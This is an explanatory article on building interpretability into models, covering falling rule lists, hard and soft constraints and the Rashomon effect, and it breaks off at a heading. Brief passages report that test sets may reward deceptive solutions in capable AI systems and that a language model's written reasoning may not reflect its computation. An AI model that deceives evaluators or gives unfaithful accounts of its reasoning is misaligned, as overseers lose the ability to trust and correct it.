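# Representation learning designed for interpretability

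## What does it mean to build interpretability into a model?

Interpretability is the degree to which people can follow how a model arrives at its output. A machine learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the formula gives good answers on a set of examples. The finished model may contain billions of weights, and it can be accurate even if nobody can make sense of them. Some researchers train the model freely and then use a separate method to explain it, which is called post-hoc explanation. Others restrict the model before or during training so that people can follow it without a separate method, which makes it interpretable by construction. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) call the two approaches "post hoc" and "intrinsic" in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of methods for studying the inside of neural networks.

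### What a network learns

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before into new numbers. The numbers between the raw input and the output are the network's representation of the input. Engineers used to choose what these numbers measured by hand, for instance by writing a program that measured the edges in a photograph, but in representation learning the network learns them during training.

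The convolutional network, a common design for images, makes this concrete. Take a picture four pixels wide and four high, with two black columns on the left (value 0) and two white columns on the right (value 1). A filter is a small grid of weights; let this one be two by two, with −1 in both cells of its left column and +1 in both cells of its right. The network lays the filter over every two-by-two patch in turn, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it and adds up the four products. An all-black patch gives 0. So does an all-white patch, because the weights cancel. A patch that straddles the border gives 2. The filter fits in nine positions, so the result is a grid of nine numbers, the filter's feature map:

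| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |

The feature map records where the picture steps from dark to light. Real networks have hundreds of filters, and those in later layers take earlier feature maps as input, so they can respond to larger patterns such as an eye or a wheel. Near the end there is usually a fully connected layer, in which each output is a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs. In the toy network, a fully connected layer that produced scores for "edge" and "no edge" would need nine weights for each score.

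This filter is easy to interpret only because its weights were set by hand. Nothing in ordinary training makes a filter respond to just one thing that a person could name. Räuker and colleagues collect reports of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, and mention a hypothesis that these neurons let a network store information more efficiently. If that is right, forbidding them may reduce performance.

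A model can be interpretable by construction without learning a representation. One example is a falling rule list, an ordered series of if-then rules in which the estimated risk decreases from one rule to the next. It uses features such as a patient's age as given, and the designer restricts only how the rules combine them. An interpretable convolutional network does learn a representation, and the designer restricts that representation through training that pushes each filter in a late layer towards a single object part. This difference is decisive for images and text. As Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, linear models and decision trees rely on inputs that already mean something to the reader. A rule about the brightness of pixel 4,017 doesn't help a reader understand the model, however short it is.

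### Reasons for restricting a model in advance

The best-known argument for building interpretability into a model comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which concerns decisions such as parole, bail and medical treatment. A post-hoc explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the original. Rudin argues that it must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original on every input, the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases misdescribes it in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

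Even a good imitation of a model may work differently from the model itself. COMPAS is a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of its scores that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race as well. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a model can use race to imitate a program that uses only the other two. Rudin leaves open whether COMPAS depends on race, but argues that the imitation could not settle the question. She criticises saliency maps for a different reason. They highlight the parts of an image that matter to a network's output, but do not show what the network does with them. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

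The argument applies most strongly to imitations and heat maps. It is weaker against post-hoc methods that switch off a unit inside the network and record what changes, because these test the model itself. Räuker and colleagues say such methods provide causal evidence, but add that the effect of one unit can depend on which others are off at the same time.

Rudin also has practical reasons for preferring transparent models. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms contain an error. The program also ignores how serious the current offence is, so judges have to weigh that separately. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this, and with a transparent model they could see it. In their survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin, Chen and colleagues say that a readable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and that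 people may well decide not to. Rudin, Chen and colleagues see little need for interpretability in advertising, or where a person can check the output afterwards.

One reason to build interpretability into a model is to make much more capable AI systems safe. Developers mostly judge a system by its performance on test sets, but Räuker and colleagues warn that these can fail to reveal undesirable solutions such as deception, and can even reward them. Deployment also brings situations that no simulation contained, partly because other people change their behaviour in response to the system. On this view, developers who want to rule out a catastrophe before release need to inspect the system's internals. Large networks may not be readable by default, and designing a capable and readable one by hand looks very hard. The proposal is therefore to regularise for transparency by adding a term to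 the training objective that favours readable networks, and to let training search for one that is also capable. Proponents hope this will sacrifice little performance, because deep networks often perform well under tight restrictions. Sceptics answer that the demonstrations so far involve simple tasks. They add that probably nobody can trace how a laptop loads a web page all the way down to the logic gates, even though people designed the laptop.

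### Where the restriction can go

A designer can restrict four things, and each restriction leaves something else free.

| What the designer restricts | Example | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| The form of the decision rule | A falling rule list | Whether the inputs mean anything to a reader |
| The meaning of internal units | A convolutional network whose filters each respond to one object part | How later layers combine the units |
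| The route from units to output | A network whose output depends only on its scores for named concepts, such as "striped" | Whether each score tracks its concept and nothing more |
| The number of connections | A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, in which most weights are zero | What the remaining units stand for |

Many designs combine several of these constraints. For example, a network that predicts through named concepts typically restricts what its units can represent and how information reaches the output, and it often ends in a simple linear rule.

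Restricting the route has a cost that information theory makes precise. Let $Z$ be the input, $C$ the concept scores that the network computes from it, $\hat{Y}$ the prediction that it computes from those scores, and $Y$ the right answer. Barbiero and colleagues write

$$I(Y;\hat{Y}) \le I(Y;C) \le I(Y;Z),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Each step can lose information about the answer and none can add any. If two species of bird differ only in leg length and the list of concepts covers only colour and beak shape, no later layer can separate them.

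### Hard and soft constraints

Rudin and colleagues put the whole approach into one optimisation problem. In compact notation it is

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; L(f) + \lambda P(f) \quad \text{such that } f \text{ obeys } H.$$

Here $f$ is a candidate model from a family $\mathcal{F}$, $L(f)$ is its average error on the training examples, $P(f)$ is a penalty for being hard to read, and $\lambda$ is a number that the designer sets. The condition $H$ at the end is a hard constraint, so a model that breaks it is not a candidate, however accurate it is. The choice of $\mathcal{F}$ is also a hard constraint. The penalty is a soft constraint, so a model that is hard to read is penalized but remains a candidate.

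The size of a decision tree can be limited by a hard or a soft constraint. A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in leaves, each holding a prediction. A maximum of eight leaves is a hard constraint. A soft constraint adds a penalty of $\lambda$ to the loss for every leaf. If the loss is the share of wrong predictions and $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra leaf lowers the total only if it removes more than one error per hundred examples.

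In controlled experiments, Barbiero and colleagues found that properties imposed through the loss held only approximately, and only on inputs like those in training, while properties built into the architecture held for every input. Hard constraints therefore seem to give the stronger guarantee, and designers know how to use them to fix the route to the output and the form of the rule. But none of the several dozen methods that Barbiero and colleagues compared builds in the meaning of the concepts. Each one assumes it, encourages it through a penalty, repairs it after training or ignores it. This is perhaps unsurprising, since designers can specify the paths between layers directly, but a model learns what people mean by "striped" only through examples.

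So the meaning of units depends largely on penalties, which are formulas used as proxies for how understandable a model is. Training lowers the penalty, but the model may not become easier to understand. One such proxy is sparsity, the use of few inputs or few connections. Rudin and colleagues consider it useful for tables of meaningful features, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once, but they doubt that anyone would find an image classifier readable because it used only a few pixels. The evidence from inside networks is mixed. Räuker and colleagues cite one study that found individual neurons no easier to interpret after pruning, which deletes many of a network's weights, and another that found the neurons that survived compression easier to interpret. Fewer connections do make it easier to analyze how neurons relate to one another, even if the individual neurons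 are no easier to interpret.

### Three tests for the evidence

Calling a model interpretable can therefore mean several things, and it helps to ask three questions of any evidence for the claim. Do the model's internal units match what people take them to mean? Is the explanation faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produces the output? Can a person use the explanation to predict what the model will do, or to correct the model?

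Barbiero and colleagues tested whether three models that handle both images and text could correctly rank copies of a handwritten digit in steadily stronger red. The models disagreed with one another and often with the true order, and two of them could change their answer when the same two images swapped places. Developers use such models to label concepts cheaply, so a unit called "red" may not match its name because it may have been trained on labels that do not track redness.

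The same researchers examined the faithfulness of chain-of-thought, the written reasoning that a language model produces alongside its answer. They scored Qwen2.5 on a scale from 0, where the answer varies only along with the stated reasoning, to 1, where the two vary independently. The scores were consistently above 0.8. The measure relies on gradients, which describe the effect of very small changes, so it does not show how the answer would change if the reasoning were completely rewritten. Still, the high scores give little support for treating the stated reasoning as an account of the model's computation.

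Räuker and colleagues treat an interpretation as a hypothesis. They say it has value only to the extent that it helps people make correct predictions, and that it holds only for the kind of data on which someone has tested it.

A model can compute its output from labelled concepts even when the labels are wrong. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that decides whether a digit is even using two concepts, "zero" and "one", whose labels are swapped. For a picture of a zero, the unit labelled "one" is on and the model correctly outputs "even", so its accuracy on the task doesn't reveal the mistake. The explanation is faithful in the sense that the output is computed from the two units. But a user who notices the mistake and corrects both units will turn a right answer into a wrong one.

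### Attempts at a formal definition

Rudin holds that no all-purpose definition of interpretability can exist, because the useful restrictions differ from one field to the next. Two recent papers try to be more exact. In 2025 Barbiero and colleagues defined a model $m$ as interpretable for a user if there is a translation $\tau$, from the model's terms into the user's, such that

$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x,$$

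where $h$ is the user's own reasoning. One can run the model and translate its answer, or translate the input and let the user work out the answer, and the results must agree. If they agree only on some inputs, the model is partly interpretable.

The definition is very permissive, because any function is interpretable in principle given a suitable translation and a suitable user. It is also impossible to check directly, since even a ten-by-ten grid of black-or-white pixels allows $2^{100}$ pictures, about $10^{30}$. Describing the input by a few concepts makes checking feasible, because ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations, which a person could go through. This works provided that the concepts capture nearly everything relevant to the task, the output depends only on them, and the translation preserves their meaning.

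*The Standard Interpretable Model* starts from three premises about a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. First, any change that makes an object look redder to the user must raise the model's score for "red", though the size of the increase does not matter. Second, a change that leaves every concept score unchanged must also leave the output unchanged. Third, the rule that combines the concepts must belong to a class the user can reason about, such as linear functions.

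The two papers share four authors but differ on points that affect design. A rule with a thousand conditions can be interpretable under the 2025 definition, though hard to use, but under the 2026 premises it is not interpretable to any human reader. The 2025 blueprint for an interpretable model includes sparsity, which the 2026 paper treats as one option among many. The papers differ most on how to keep a model accurate when its concepts leave out something relevant. The 2025 paper suggests letting the weights of the final rule vary with the raw input, so that "round" might count for more in one picture than in another. The 2026 premises don't allow this in a strictly interpretable model, because information would then reach the output without passing through the concepts. The 2026 paper prefers adding a separate component that supplies the missing information and that the user can switch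 off.

Barbiero and colleagues argue that once the premises are fixed, interpretability is a mathematical property of the model and can be measured without a user study. But the premises depend on the user, and Barbiero and colleagues concede that this part does require studies with people. For example, how long a rule a judge or a doctor can follow has to be found by studying them, because it can't be derived.

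## What does a falling rule list constrain?

In a falling rule list, the first rule that fits a case gives its estimated risk, and later rules never give a higher one. Wang and Rudin introduced the model in *Falling Rule Lists* (2015) for medicine, where staff want to find and treat the patients in most danger first. The rules for these patients are always at the top of the list. An ordinary decision tree can hold the same information, but its high-risk leaves may lie in different branches, so the user has to search the whole tree to find them.

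### Clauses and their order

Training begins with a separate program that collects candidate if-clauses. Wang and Rudin used FP-Growth, a standard algorithm for finding combinations of features that often occur together. It works on yes-or-no features, so quantities such as age first have to be divided into ranges. In the experiments, a clause could have at most two conditions and had to hold for at least 5% of the examples. Both limits are hard constraints, because only these clauses can enter the list. For a dataset of 961 breast tumours seen in mammograms, 43 clauses qualified.

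Training then chooses some of the clauses and puts them in order. This is one of the lists that Wang and Rudin obtained for the mammograms:

| Rule | Condition | Tumours | Risk of malignancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Irregular shape and age 60 or over | 230 | 85.22% |
| 1 | Spiculated (spiky) margin and age 45 or over | 64 | 78.13% |
| 2 | Ill-defined margin and age 60 or over | 39 | 69.23% |
| 3 | Irregular shape | 153 | 63.40% |
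| 4 | Lobular shape and density 2 or more | 63 | 39.68% |
| 5 | Round shape and age 60 or over | 46 | 26.09% |
| 6 | None of the above | 366 | 10.38% |

A patient of 50 whose tumour has an irregular shape and a spiculated margin is too young for rule 0 but fits rule 1, so the estimated risk is 78.13%. Rule 3 also fits, but only the first match counts. A patient of 65 with a round, smooth-edged tumour fails rules 0 to 4 and matches rule 5, at 26.09%. Explanations therefore get longer as the estimated risk falls. The full explanation for an estimate of 10.38% is that none of the six rules applied.

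The order also changes what each rule means. The only condition in rule 3 is an irregular shape, but its malignancy rate of 63.40% applies only to irregular tumours that no earlier rule matched. Irregular tumours in patients of 60 or over have already matched rule 0, and many of those with spiculated margins have matched rule 1.

The counts in the list let us estimate the malignancy rate for all irregular tumours. Rule 0 covers 230 of them, 196 malignant, and rule 3 covers another 153, 97 malignant. Rule 2 cannot contain any, since an irregular tumour in a patient of that age would have matched rule 0. Rule 1 covers 50 malignant and 14 benign tumours, any number of which may be irregular. The overall rate is therefore between 74%, if all the benign ones and none of the malignant ones are irregular, and 79%, if the reverse is true. Someone who read only rule 3, where the rate is 63%, would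 underestimate the overall rate by more than ten percentage points.

### Why the risk cannot rise

Wang and Rudin give each rule $l$ a score $r_l$ and convert it into a probability $p_l$ with the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. They write the score as $r_l = \log v_l$, which gives

$$p_l = \frac{e^{r_l}}{1+e^{r_l}} = \frac{v_l}{1+v_l}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v_l = \frac{p_l}{1-p_l}.$$

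The quantity $v_l$ is therefore the odds, the number of malignant tumours for each benign one. A risk of 85.22% corresponds to odds of about 5.77. The constraint enters through the way the odds are built up:

$$v_l = K\,\gamma_l\,\gamma_{l+1}\cdots\gamma_{L-1}, \qquad v_L = K, \qquad K > 0, \qquad \text{every } \gamma \ge 1.$$

Here $L$ is the number of rules, not counting the final "none of the above", which has odds $K$. It follows that $v_l = \gamma_l v_{l+1}$, so each $\gamma_l$ is the factor by which the odds grow from one rule to the rule above it. Since every $\gamma_l$ is at least 1, the odds cannot increase down the list, and neither can the probability, because it rises and falls with the odds.

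This makes the falling order a hard constraint. Training can change $K$ and the factors, but every permitted choice gives a falling list. The formula also rules out nothing more than it should, because any falling list with risks strictly between 0 and 1 has a set of factors that reproduces it. (One line of the paper prints the inequality between neighbouring scores the wrong way round, though the definition of the model has it right.)

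In the mammogram list, the final risk of 10.38% gives $K = 0.1038/0.8962 \approx 0.1158$. Rule 5 has odds of $0.2609/0.7391 \approx 0.3530$, so the last factor, $\gamma_5$, is $0.3530/0.1158 \approx 3.05$. The other factors, from the bottom up, are 1.86, 2.63, 1.30, 1.59 and 1.61, and multiplying $K$ by all six gives the top rule's odds of 5.77. These values reproduce the printed percentages, which are the proportions observed in the data. The trained values may differ slightly because they also depend on the prior.

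### The prior and the search

The prior is a probability distribution over lists that expresses what the user expects before seeing the data. In Wang and Rudin's model, the number of rules follows a Poisson distribution whose mean the user chooses, and they set it to 8. Clauses are drawn at random from the mined collection, without repeats, and the user can give more weight to preferred kinds. $K$ and the factors have Gamma distributions, which for the factors are cut off below 1. The prior therefore limits the length of the list only softly, since a list of twenty rules is improbable under the prior but can still be selected if it fits the data much better than shorter lists.

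From 43 clauses one can form about 4.4 billion ordered lists of six rules, so Wang and Rudin search with simulated annealing instead of trying them all. The program starts from one list and makes a random change to it, choosing between four moves:

- swap two rules
- replace a rule with an unused clause
- insert a new rule
- remove a rule

For each new list, the program works out the best $K$ and factors, then compares the new list with the current one by posterior probability, which combines the prior with the fit to the data. It always keeps a better list, and it keeps a worse one with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the drop in the logarithm of the posterior and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. With $T = 1$, the value in the main experiments, the program accepts a drop of 1 about 37% of the time and a drop of 5 less than 1% of the time. Accepting some worse lists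 helps the program leave a list that no single move can improve.

The usual methods for growing decision trees are greedy: they pick the question that looks best at each point and never go back, whereas simulated annealing can revise any rule at any time. A run of 5,000 steps took between 35 and 102 seconds, depending on the dataset. In simulations with 100 clauses and a known list of five rules, the lists it found came closer to the true one as the sample grew. But the method does not prove that no better list exists.

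Wang and Rudin also describe a way to draw many lists from the posterior, which would show how uncertain the single best list is. It alternates between two steps. Metropolis–Hastings sampling changes the rules with the same four moves, and Gibbs sampling redraws $K$ and each factor in turn while holding everything else fixed. To make the Gibbs step easy, they add two helper variables for each patient. One, $\zeta$, comes from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The other, $U$, is a count from a Poisson distribution with mean $\zeta v$, and the patient counts as positive if $U$ is above zero. Averaging over $\zeta$ gives

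$$P(U = 0) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\zeta v}\, e^{-\zeta}\, d\zeta = \frac{1}{1+v},$$

so the chance of a positive is still $v/(1+v)$ and the model has not changed. Given the helper variables, however, $K$ and the factors have Gamma distributions, which a computer can sample directly. The accuracy results come from the single best list in each case, not from these samples.

### What the restriction cost in accuracy

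The main experiment used records of 7,944 patients from a large US hospital, none of whom had been readmitted before. Each model predicted from 33 features whether a patient would return within 30 days. Wang and Rudin used five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the data, testing on the remaining fifth, and repeating until every fifth had served as the test set. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. They ran the same comparison on four public datasets. In the table, logistic regression converts a weighted sum of features into a probability, a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, and CART is a standard greedy method for growing a single tree.

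| Dataset | Examples | Falling rule list | Logistic regression | Random forest | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 7,944 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Spam | 4,601 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Mammograms | 961 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Breast cancer | 683 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Cars | 1,728 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Wang and Rudin conclude that the falling list lost no accuracy on the readmission data. This is a fair conclusion because scores varied by about 0.02 from fold to fold, as much as the gap between the list and logistic regression. They also tuned the settings of logistic regression but not those of their own method. The list's lead over the other two methods is weak evidence of its accuracy, since CART did little better than chance and a support vector machine, usually a strong method, reached only 0.62, which they could not explain.

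The list trained on all the readmission data has eight rules. The first rule covers 770 patients who had bed sores and had missed appointments, and their readmission risk is 33.25%. The 3,031 patients who match no rule are at the bottom of the list, with a risk of 0.88%. The first six rules cover 31% of the patients and, by the counts in the list, about 80% of the readmissions. A ward that could follow up only a third of its patients could use these rules to choose them, although a list always performs somewhat better on its training data.

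The loss on spam is harder to dismiss. With an AUROC of 0.91, the falling list ranks a random spam message below a random legitimate one about 9% of the time, three times as often as logistic regression does. This is probably because spam is marked by many weak signs. Logistic regression can add up all 57 features, but a falling list assigns each message to a single rule with at most two conditions, and every message under the same rule gets the same score. Logistic regression beat the falling list on all five datasets. Since it is also a fairly simple model, the table is better evidence of how much performance this particular form loses than of whether accurate simple models exist.

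The choice of candidate clauses also affects performance. On the cars data, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.60 when Wang and Rudin took their clauses from nFoil, a program that learns rules for a different purpose, instead of from FP-Growth. nFoil supplied 25 clauses, while FP-Growth supplied 190.

### What the form does and does not guarantee

Regardless of how well training went, every list the method can produce has a fixed order, clauses no longer than the user allows, and estimated risks that never rise down the list, and a user can always find the one rule that decided a case.

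However, the guarantee covers only the estimated risks, not the rates a hospital will see next year. In the mammogram list, rule 2's risk is estimated from only 39 tumours. It is about 6 percentage points higher than rule 3's, but the standard error of that difference is about 8 points, so their order could easily reverse in a new sample.

A falling list also does not show what causes the outcome. Missed appointments appear in four of the eight readmission rules, but reminding patients of their appointments would not necessarily keep them out of hospital. Illness might cause both the missed appointments and the readmissions. The feature names also need careful reading. "MaxCare" means a patient is confined to bed, and "NegativeIdeation" covers violent thoughts as well as suicidal ones. If another hospital records these features differently, the same rule will select different patients.

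Several falling rule lists can fit the same data almost equally well. In *Falling Trees*, Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026) collected falling lists whose training loss was within 0.02 of the best they had found. With one condition per clause, the average number of such lists per dataset ranged from 1 to 83. With up to two conditions, it ranged from 15 to about 2,160, and was highest for the COMPAS data on rearrest. These counts don't measure how different the lists are, and some lists may differ only in the order of two rules. Still, a clinician who attaches meaning to the exact wording of a particular rule is probably overinterpreting it. A large set of near-equal lists also lets experts reject a rule that makes no medical sense and pick another list that is almost as accurate. This is slow with the earlier algorithms because they return only one list per run.

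### From a prior to explicit costs

Chen and Rudin (2018), in *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists*, replaced the prior with a cost that the user states directly. For $n$ training examples, the program minimises

$$\frac{w \times \text{missed positives} + \text{false alarms}}{n} + C \times \text{number of rules},$$

on condition that the observed share of positives never rises down the list. A missed positive costs $w$ times as much as a false alarm. It is therefore worth treating a case as positive when $wp > 1-p$, that is, when its risk $p$ exceeds $1/(1+w)$.

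One example uses data on 45,211 clients of a bank, 5,289 of whom took out a term deposit after a marketing call. The first rule selects clients who had said yes in an earlier campaign and had no credit in default, 65% of whom subscribed. The second selects people of 60 or over with no credit in default (28%), and the third selects people under 30 without a housing loan (25%). The subscription rate falls to 7% at the end of the list. Both the oldest and the youngest clients are near the top, so the rate can fall along the list without moving in one direction with age.

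The program builds many lists, choosing clauses partly at random, and abandons a partial list as soon as it can prove that no useful list starts that way. For example, it stops if the share of positives is larger among the remaining cases than among those covered by the last rule, because no way of dividing up the remaining cases can then keep the list falling.

Another check sets a lower limit on a list's loss. The bank list's top rule caught 978 subscribers and 531 other clients, leaving 4,311 subscribers to find. Because the list must fall, no later rule can have a better ratio than 978 to 531. Even an ideal rule that found all the remaining subscribers would therefore bring in at least $4{,}311 \times 531/978 \approx 2{,}341$ other clients. If $w$ is 7 and one ignores the tiny penalty per rule, no list with this beginning can have a loss below $(531 + 2{,}341)/45{,}211 \approx 0.064$.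 Once the program has found a list with a lower loss, it can drop this beginning. The limit is very loose this early in the list, since the complete bank list has a loss of about 0.56 by the same measure. Even so, the checks together left the program at most 60 of the 276 available clauses to consider at any step after the first few iterations.

On the bank data, Chen and Rudin's program tended to reach a lower objective value sooner than the Bayesian method. They acknowledge that the Bayesian method is not designed to minimize this objective, so the comparison favors the newer program. As classifiers, the lists performed about as well as random forests, boosted trees and several kinds of single tree.

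Chen and Rudin also point out a weakness of the hard constraint. Suppose that 14 of 19 cases are positive and that every available clause picks out 8 positives and 3 negatives. That group is 73% positive, but 6 of the 8 remaining cases are positive, or 75%, so no falling list can contain a rule, even though a difference this small is very likely chance. They propose a "softly falling" list instead. The program penalizes each rise rather than forbidding it, then lowers any estimate that exceeds an earlier one. In the example, both groups would get 73%. The final list still falls, but its estimates no longer match the data exactly.

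### Falling treatment effects

*Causal Falling Rule Lists* (Wang and Rudin, 2017) adapts the method to deciding whom to treat by requiring the treatment effect, rather than the risk, to decrease down the list. Each rule defines a group, and a separate regression within each group adjusts for other differences between its members. The result has a causal meaning only if the data include everything that influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare, an assumption that has to be justified from outside the model.

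They tried it on the hourly wages of 7,548 people in a 1995 US census survey, counting being male as the "treatment". They acknowledge that nobody could carry out this treatment, so the example measures the wage gap between men and women. The gap falls from $5.49 an hour for white people in professional specialties to $0.55 in the last group.

A hard constraint on order can hide evidence that the order is wrong. Wang and Rudin also estimated the gap in each group by matching men with similar women, and those estimates do not fall steadily from group to group. The fifth of the seven groups contains more than half the sample. Matching puts its gap at $2.73, the second largest, while the list puts it at $1.86. Someone who used the list to decide which groups to help first would leave this group until fifth. The list's estimates are higher than the matching estimates in the first four groups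 and lower in the last three. This suggests that the constraint stretches the differences between groups to fit the required order, although Wang and Rudin say that it inevitably inflates the effects relative to matching.

### From lists to trees

Recent work has relaxed different parts of the design. *Neural Rule Lists* (Xu, 2025) does not use mined clauses. Its method learns where to cut each feature, how to combine the conditions and how to order the rules in a single training process. The finished model is a strict rule list, but its risks do not have to fall.

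Babbar and colleagues still require risk to fall, but they allow more tree shapes. A rule list with one condition per rule is a very lopsided decision tree, in which every question leads to at least one final answer, or leaf. In their falling trees, a question can also lead to two further sets of questions. A leaf next to a subtree must have at least as high a risk as every leaf inside that subtree. The tree no longer places patients in a single order of falling risk. If the opening question leads to two subtrees, each can have its own high-risk leaves, and the user may have to look in both.

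Their program, GRAVITree, searches all trees within a set depth and leaf size, apart from a small approximation in how it stores intermediate results. It adds a penalty for each branching, and a large enough penalty leaves only falling lists, which made it possible to compare lists and trees on 21 datasets. Falling trees had a lower average test error than lists on 18 datasets, the same error on one and a higher error on two. On the car data, the error was 14% for trees and 38% for lists. However, lists needed fewer questions to reach a decision about a positive case on 20 of the 21 datasets.

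A further experiment removed only the falling constraint from the trees. The average test error with the constraint was never more than about 0.03 higher than without it, and was often lower. The falling order therefore seems to reduce accuracy little, while arranging the rules in a single chain, as a list does, seems to reduce it more. These are averages over many near-equal trees, though, and an unrestricted search can find individual trees that do better. On the mushroom data, trees from a program without the falling constraint had an error of 0.7%, against 3.0% for falling trees.

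Babbar and colleagues also predicted deaths in intensive care from MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records. The data contained 3,148 patients who died and 27,090 who survived. The researchers discarded survivors at random until the two groups were the same size, which made the odds of death in each leaf about 8.6 times too high for the original patients. A leaf marked 50% therefore corresponds to a real risk of about 10%.

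On the balanced data, a falling list classified 66% of the test patients correctly, and the best falling tree, with two branchings, reached 71%. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many trees, reached 73% from the same yes-or-no features and 78% from the original measurements. Converting the measurements to yes-or-no features, which happens before any rule is learned, therefore accounts for 5 of the 12 points between the falling list and the best model.

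## Can simple models match opaque ones, and what changes when the input is raw data?

Falling rule lists lose accuracy on some datasets, but another kind of readable model might fit the same data better. Rudin and colleagues call the choice between interpretability and accuracy a false dichotomy, and say there is no scientific evidence of a general trade-off. But they acknowledge that making a model sparser almost always lowers its accuracy somewhat, especially when the model is extremely small.

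### The case against a trade-off

Part of their argument is that developers seldom train a model once and stop. They look at the results, find errors in the data, change the features and train again, which is easier if they can see how the model works. In a well-known example from 2015, Caruana and colleagues predicted deaths from pneumonia with a model that added up separate contributions from individual features and pairs of features. The model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, because hospitals had treated these patients more aggressively and so improved their survival. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit first would have given them lower priority. An opaque model could have learned the same pattern, and test data from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem.

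Rudin and colleagues also argue from fixed datasets. On tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of past strokes, most algorithms are about equally accurate, and logistic regression is often hard to beat. COMPAS seems to be no more accurate than a very small decision tree that uses a couple of variables.

### Why many good models may include a simple one

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models $\mathcal{F}$ as

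$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F},\theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \},$$

where $\hat{L}$ is the training loss, $\hat{f}$ is the model with the lowest loss and $\theta$ is a margin that the user chooses. If the best model gets 10% of the training examples wrong and $\theta = 0.05$, the set contains every model that gets at most 15% wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that belongs to the set.

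A larger set of good models is more likely to include a simple one. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 models are good and that 526 of the 100,000 are simple. If the simple models are a random sample, the chance that all of them are bad is about $0.99^{526}$, or half a percent. If only 0.1% of the models are good, it takes about 5,156 simple models to reach the same confidence. Semenova and colleagues admit that this case is artificial, since nobody picks simple models at random, but they argue that simple models may still be spread fairly evenly among complex ones.

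*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) illustrates a second version of the argument, which does not need random sampling. This version assumes that every complex model has a simple model within distance $\delta$, where distance measures how much the two models' outputs differ. Non-overlapping balls of radius $\delta$ inside the Rashomon set therefore each contain a different simple model. A larger set has room for more of these balls, so it contains more simple models.

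This argument relies largely on the assumption that a simple model is always close by. Semenova and colleagues also require a smooth loss, which changes by at most $K$ times the distance between two models. Together, these assumptions imply that the simple model nearest to $\hat{f}$ has a loss at most $K\delta$ higher than the best, even if the Rashomon set is small. The size of the set mainly affects how many accurate simple models there are to choose from.

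*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) traces large Rashomon sets to noise in the data. Noise forces the user to choose from a less complex class of models, and a larger fraction of that class then performs about equally well.

### What the experiments found

Most of the conditions in these theorems are hard to check, so Semenova and colleagues looked for indirect signs on 38 public tabular classification datasets. They trained five standard algorithms, ranging from logistic regression to random forests, on each dataset. To estimate the Rashomon ratio, they sampled 250,000 decision trees of depth seven for each training split and counted those within five percentage points of the best result. On the datasets with the largest ratios, the five algorithms performed within about 5% of one another in training, and their accuracy on new data was within about 5% of their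 training accuracy.

Semenova and colleagues call this evidence for their theory, though not proof. A "large" ratio in these experiments was about $10^{-37}$ or $10^{-38}$ percent. By the sampling argument above, even at the higher figure, a simple class would need roughly $5 \times 10^{39}$ models before one could be confident that it contained a good one. The experiments support a correlation between large ratios and similar performance, but they do not show that a small class of readable models must contain an accurate one.

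The correlation can still help in deciding whether to look for a readable model. Searching for the best sparse model can take a great deal of computing, while running several standard algorithms takes little. If those algorithms all score about the same without overfitting, the search is more likely to succeed.

Semenova and colleagues also studied how complex a model needs to be for a given problem. On these 38 datasets and 14 regression datasets, they allowed steadily more complex models, such as deeper trees. At first, the training error fell while the Rashomon ratio stayed level or grew. Later, the error stopped falling and the ratio shrank. The level of complexity at this turning point was often a good choice.

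### Simpler may still be too complex

A simpler model may not be simple enough to understand. In the sampling theorem, "simpler" means only that the model comes from a smaller class. A tree with 300 leaves is simpler than one with 3,000, but few people could follow either.

Evidence from larger networks has the same gap. D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of image, language and clinical models that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies had nearly identical test scores, but their results on stress tests, such as tests of fairness across groups, sometimes varied ten times as much. This suggests that developers can improve a second property of a model, possibly a measure of interpretability, without losing accuracy. But a model that scores slightly better on that measure is still far from understandable, and making it understandable may well reduce its accuracy. The top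 models on public leaderboards are usually not interpretable, and we can't determine from the Rashomon argument whether no interpretable model matches them or nobody has found one yet.

### Tables and raw data

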